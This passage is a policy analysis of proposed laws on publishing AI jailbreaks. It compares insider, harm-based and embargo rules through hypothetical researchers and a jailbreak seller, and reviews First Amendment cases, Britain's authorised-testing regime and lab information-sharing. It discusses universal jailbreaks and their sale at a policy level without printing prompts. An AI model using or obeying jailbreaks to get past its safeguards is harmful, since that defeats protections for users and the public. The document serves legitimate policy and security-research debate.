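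Omar helps build safeguards at Corvid, which has left a universal jailbreak unfixed for a year, and he wants to warn the public. Beth, a student, has written a paper on a general jailbreaking method that works on several companies' models, and has removed the full prompts and the dangerous answers. Ines reported her universal jailbreak to Corvid and the testing body 120 days ago and has heard nothing from Corvid. Dale sells tested jailbreaks under a false name and does not ask what his customers want them for.

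| | Insider rule | Harm-based ban | Timed embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | May give the warning, but commits an offence if he publishes the prompts | May give the warning, but is at risk if he publishes the prompts | May publish everything once he has reported it, because Corvid has known for a year |
| Beth | Free to publish | Probably free to publish | Must report to each developer and wait |
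| Ines | Free to publish | May describe the flaw, but is at risk if she posts the prompts | Free to publish since day 90 |
| Dale | Commits no offence | Commits an offence only if prosecutors prove what he intended or knew | Commits an offence by selling without reporting |

The insider rule lets Omar warn of the flaw but not prove it exists. If Corvid replied that the flaw was trivial or that it had fixed it months ago, Omar would commit a crime by showing that the prompts still worked. A clause allowing him to give the prompts to a testing body would solve most of this problem. California's law on advanced AI already requires a state office to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. But a flaw that nobody has yet exploited may not count as an incident.

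The rule would also deter some people from publishing what it allows. A tester who once worked for Corvid under contract might later find the same jailbreak using her own account. She would be free to publish it, but might have to convince a court that she had not learned of it at work. Magnet Forensics and its former contractor are disputing a similar question about an iPhone flaw. Cautious testers would either refuse contracts with developers or stop publishing about models they had tested.

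The harm-based ban seems to be aimed at people like Dale, but he has a good chance of escaping it. Prosecutors have evidence of his intent if he advertises help with weapons. But if he advertises uncensored fiction and most of his customers want just that, prosecutors will struggle to prove he knew serious harm was probable. The jury that acquitted ElcomSoft had similar doubts about what the company meant to do.

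The word "probably" causes a deeper problem. Suppose a jailbreak has a one in a hundred chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a thousand people. Publishing it would cause ten deaths on average, but the publisher could truthfully say that harm was unlikely. The ban would therefore miss the rare catastrophes that are the best reason for having it. Replacing "will probably" with "might" would cover them, but also much ordinary research.

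A ban that tests whether people knew the danger is also hardest on careful people. Before reporting her jailbreak, Ines measured which dangerous tasks it unblocked and how reliably. Those results help Corvid decide how urgent the repair is, but they would also be the prosecution's best evidence that she knew the danger. A researcher who worried about this might avoid measuring severity. A ban that required intent would remove that worry, but it would let Dale go free if he did not care what his customers did.

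Beth's position under the harm-based ban could change without her doing anything. Her paper gives a method, and today a stranger might need weeks to turn it into prompts. AI models can already build software exploits from published fixes. If they become equally good at writing prompts from a described method, a jury might decide that her paper was a working jailbreak.

The timed embargo treats Omar and Ines best. It also makes Dale easier to convict, since prosecutors need only show that he sold a universal jailbreak without first reporting it and waiting. It is hardest on Beth, who has to identify every developer whose model her method affects, and whose 90 days begin only when the last of them learns of it. The wait achieves little for models that people have already downloaded. But academic conferences often take that long to review a paper, and she could use the time to have colleagues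 check her results.

The embargo is most dangerous when it ends, because Ines may then post prompts that still work, even if they help someone make a biological weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would withhold the full prompts even at that stage. A better draft might let a court extend the embargo for a fixed period on the prompts alone, leaving Ines free to publish the method and its severity. She would keep most of her leverage over Corvid. In the worked example on exploited time, the benefit of a deadline came from faster repair, not from publishing the prompts.

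Long embargoes also lose their value as other models catch up. The AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A ninety-day embargo would cover between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the newer gap. If Ines's jailbreak releases only hacking skills, a one-year embargo would continue long after attackers could get the same help from a downloaded model.

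The embargo works only if developers have duties and meet them. Corvid might rather pay a small fine than reply to researchers, so the draft could end the researcher's wait early whenever a developer missed a deadline. Another law could also remove those duties. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in certain areas. Under that text, a state that had enacted the embargo might be left with the researcher's waiting period but not the developer's duty to reply.

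### Anonymous and foreign publishers

An insider rule is easier to enforce than the other two drafts because Corvid knows who had access to its list of unrepaired flaws. Under the others, the police would have to find Dale, and they may never do so if he uses a false name, takes payment in cryptocurrency and lives abroad. The FBI was able to arrest Sklyarov over a program he had written in Russia only because he came to Las Vegas.

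A government can make its law apply abroad, within limits. The British offence covering AI tools for making child abuse imagery, for example, applies to British nationals and companies outside the country. But British prosecutors could not use it to charge a foreigner who posted such a tool from his own country and never came to Britain.

A government can also pressure the websites that carry the material. Under the British law, a hosting company that did not know what a customer had stored is protected only if it removes the material promptly after finding out. This could work against a large marketplace whose owners want to stay in business. It would be much less effective against a jailbreak that people share in private messages, as the film studios found with a program far longer than a jailbreak.

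Corvid has a remedy that the film studios lacked. It could buy Dale's product, train its classifiers to block the prompts in it, and do the same with his next release. This requires no arrest and works whether he lives in Ohio or overseas. Dale could find new jailbreaks, but his customers would soon tire of paying for prompts that failed after a few days. The remedy doesn't work for downloaded models, which Corvid cannot update.

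People who publish under their own names are much easier to punish than anonymous sellers. Beth needs a degree and Ines needs a reputation, so both would probably obey a law that Dale could ignore. If enforcement against those sellers is weak, a general ban could reduce the supply of repairs more than the supply of jailbreaks.

### American constitutional limits

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or the press. Courts have never applied it to a law against publishing jailbreaks, but four rulings suggest where each draft would face constitutional problems.

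In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. The justices in the majority disagreed about what would meet that burden. Justice Stewart could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause something like endangering a troopship at sea.

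This ruling threatens the timed embargo most. A court order extending the embargo would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would do grave harm, not merely that it might. A jailbreak that gave reliable help with a biological weapon could meet that standard, but most jailbreaks would not. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the fixed 90-day period is also a prior restraint. It stops Ines from speaking at first, but she needs no official's permission afterwards, and a court would punish her only if she published too soon.

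Punishment after publication has better prospects. Justice White, joined by Stewart, wrote that he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" under laws such as section 798 on facts that would not justify a court order against publication. He also gave weight to Congress's failure to authorise such orders. Justice Marshall stressed that Congress had twice refused to make such publication unlawful. A carefully limited law on jailbreaks would therefore give the government a stronger starting position than it had in 1971. But White was writing about secrets that belonged to the government, and Ines's discovery does not belong to it.

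In a second ruling, *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected local media that published an illegally recorded phone call. An unknown person had recorded two officials of a teachers' union discussing a possible strike on a mobile phone. The publishers had at least reason to know that the recording was illegal, but they had taken no part in making it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the vote was six to three and that the subject was of public concern. Justice Stevens allowed that on "rare occasions" the law may suppress one person's speech to deter another person's crime.

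Extending the insider rule to journalists would make it vulnerable under *Bartnicki*. If Omar illegally gave the prompts to a newspaper that had done nothing to encourage him, the paper could very probably report, under *Bartnicki*'s reasoning, that Corvid had ignored a dangerous flaw for a year. Its case for printing the prompts would be weaker, because readers could understand the scandal without them. The senators who spared newspapers in 1933 reached much the same position by drafting the law narrowly. The harm-based ban and the embargo both apply to newspapers, so their drafters would need to say what an innocent recipient may print.

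*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about advocacy, could also limit the harm-based ban. Ohio had sentenced a Ku Klux Klan leader to one to ten years in prison after a television crew filmed him at a rally speaking of possible revenge against the government. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Dale's customers might act next month, next year or never, so a ban that had to meet this test would seldom apply to him.

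Prosecutors would reply that Dale is supplying a tool, not advocating anything, and that *Junger* accepted that the government may sometimes regulate what code does even though code is speech. They could also rely on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). A hired killer had murdered three people after following a published manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding him. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it. Oxford University Press's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* explains that the court distinguished abstract advocacy of crime, which the First Amendment protects, from preparing people to commit crimes, which is not protected. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *United States of America* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's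 appeal.

*Rice* gives stronger support to the part of the harm-based ban that depends on intent than to the part that depends on knowledge. The publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it meant the book to train murderers. Few defendants will concede this, and Dale certainly would not. The case was also a civil suit brought after three deaths, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* notes that the court drew on criminal cases about aiding and abetting. A ban that punished publication before anyone was harmed would go further than *Rice*. Beth's paper resembles the abstract teaching that the court protected, so *Rice* gives prosecutors little help against her.

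The insider rule is probably the safest of the three, because it applies to people who accepted a duty of confidence when they took the work. Even in the newspaper case, Justice Marshall treated it as beyond dispute that the president can discipline employees who disclose secrets. But Omar works for a company, not the government, so the government would have to justify sending him to prison with a public reason for secrecy, such as the danger of the prompts, and could not rely on Corvid's wish to avoid embarrassment.

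### A British offence with permission to test

Britain's new law on AI tools for child abuse imagery includes permission for testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act also extends an existing offence of possessing guidance on child abuse to cover guidance on making these images with AI.

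The UK government's factsheet on these measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that the main offence targets people who optimise AI models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The wording may reach further, because a "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which could cover a prompt written to get such images out of an ordinary image generator. If courts read it that way, Britain will have a general ban on one narrow kind of jailbreak, covering possession as well as publication.

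That would be a serious problem for honest testers, because they may commit several crimes by checking whether a model can produce these images. The Act contains defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but no general defence for research. Instead, a minister may make regulations that protect people whom the government has authorised to test technology. Each authorisation can carry conditions and a fee, and the minister can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may also make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine.

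The government widened this power while the bill was before Parliament. The first version of the power allowed tests only to investigate image generators built for abuse. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the replacement can provide defences to more offences, because without testing developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Hanson, said that testers would work under strict conditions and that Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

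The power to protect testers came into force on 29 June 2026, but the offences were still not in force in late August. If ministers start the offences before they have made the regulations and authorised anyone, independent testers will have no protection of their own.

Requiring permission in advance makes sense for this subject because the images are themselves illegal, few people need to do the testing, and nobody has a good reason to publish a working tool. It would suit jailbreaks for hacking much less well, because thousands of people test software for flaws, often with methods attackers also use, and a government office could not sensibly authorise them all.

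An authorisation scheme would also favour established institutions. The factsheet refers to permitting "relevant organisations" to test. American laws show a similar preference. New York, disclose.io notes, exempts accredited universities doing academic AI research from the duties it places on developers, but gives independent researchers no equivalent exemption. Beth might get permission through her university, but Ines would have to persuade officials to trust a private individual. Even if she succeeded, the British model would protect her tests but not her right to publish what she found, so she would have no more leverage over Corvid than before.

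### Private sharing among laboratories

Some benefits of publication are possible without making anything public. If Corvid shared Ines's jailbreak with other developers in confidence, they could test and repair their own models before attackers found the same weakness. If Ines was willing to wait, nobody would need to ban her from publishing in the meantime.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include most of the largest American developers, already share some information with each other. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any start-up or smaller company. A jailbreak reported to one member might therefore never reach the developers with the fewest people to look for it.

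Developers say that antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, discourages them from sharing more. A safety researcher at one company may need a lawyer's approval before writing to her counterpart at another. Lawyers find it hard to approve such contacts because their legality depends on the details, and official guidance can take months. The uncertainty increased in late 2024, when federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise attempts to copy their models, and had not discussed how to stop such attempts.

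On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan pair from each chamber of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help one another to deal with any of six kinds of AI risk. The six include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, so the bill would cover a jailbreak that gave such help, but not one that only produced insults or copied song lyrics.

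The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of a model, which competitors could otherwise use to limit supply and keep prices high. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing on a delay and have internal controls to stop staff from using shared information for other purposes. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to increase the risk, even if the companies had meant well.

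This approach has a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyber threats. Some companies remained cautious because the statement could not protect them from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress passed an exemption in 2015. An article in Just Security argues that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of it. People who helped develop the 2026 proposal wrote the article, so it is not neutral. It concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies apart, and an antitrust exemption would not change either.

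Sharing among developers could replace the publication of full prompts, which other developers need and the public mostly does not. It would be a worse substitute for publishing Beth's general method, which is also useful to people outside the companies who design new defences or check whether old ones work. If only developers saw the method, academics might keep testing their defences against weaker attacks and reporting misleadingly good results.

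Sharing also creates a risk, because a thief or disloyal employee could take the working prompts from any company that receives them. Developers could reduce this risk by sending the full prompts only to companies whose models failed a limited test. A trusted intermediary could run the test, so that most companies would learn only whether their own model was vulnerable.

The bill would allow companies to share but would not require them to. SpaceXAI could still send an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak and pass the report to nobody. The bill also would not require a company that received a warning to act on it, or to tell customers that a safeguard had failed. If every developer had the same unrepaired weakness, they might all know about it while the public kept trusting their models.

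Independent researchers would gain little, because the bill protects companies from antitrust claims but does not protect Ines from a lawsuit or a closed account. Corvid could send her jailbreak to five rivals on the day she reported it and still hold her to a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. It would not have to tell her that the other companies had the jailbreak, or whether any had fixed their models.
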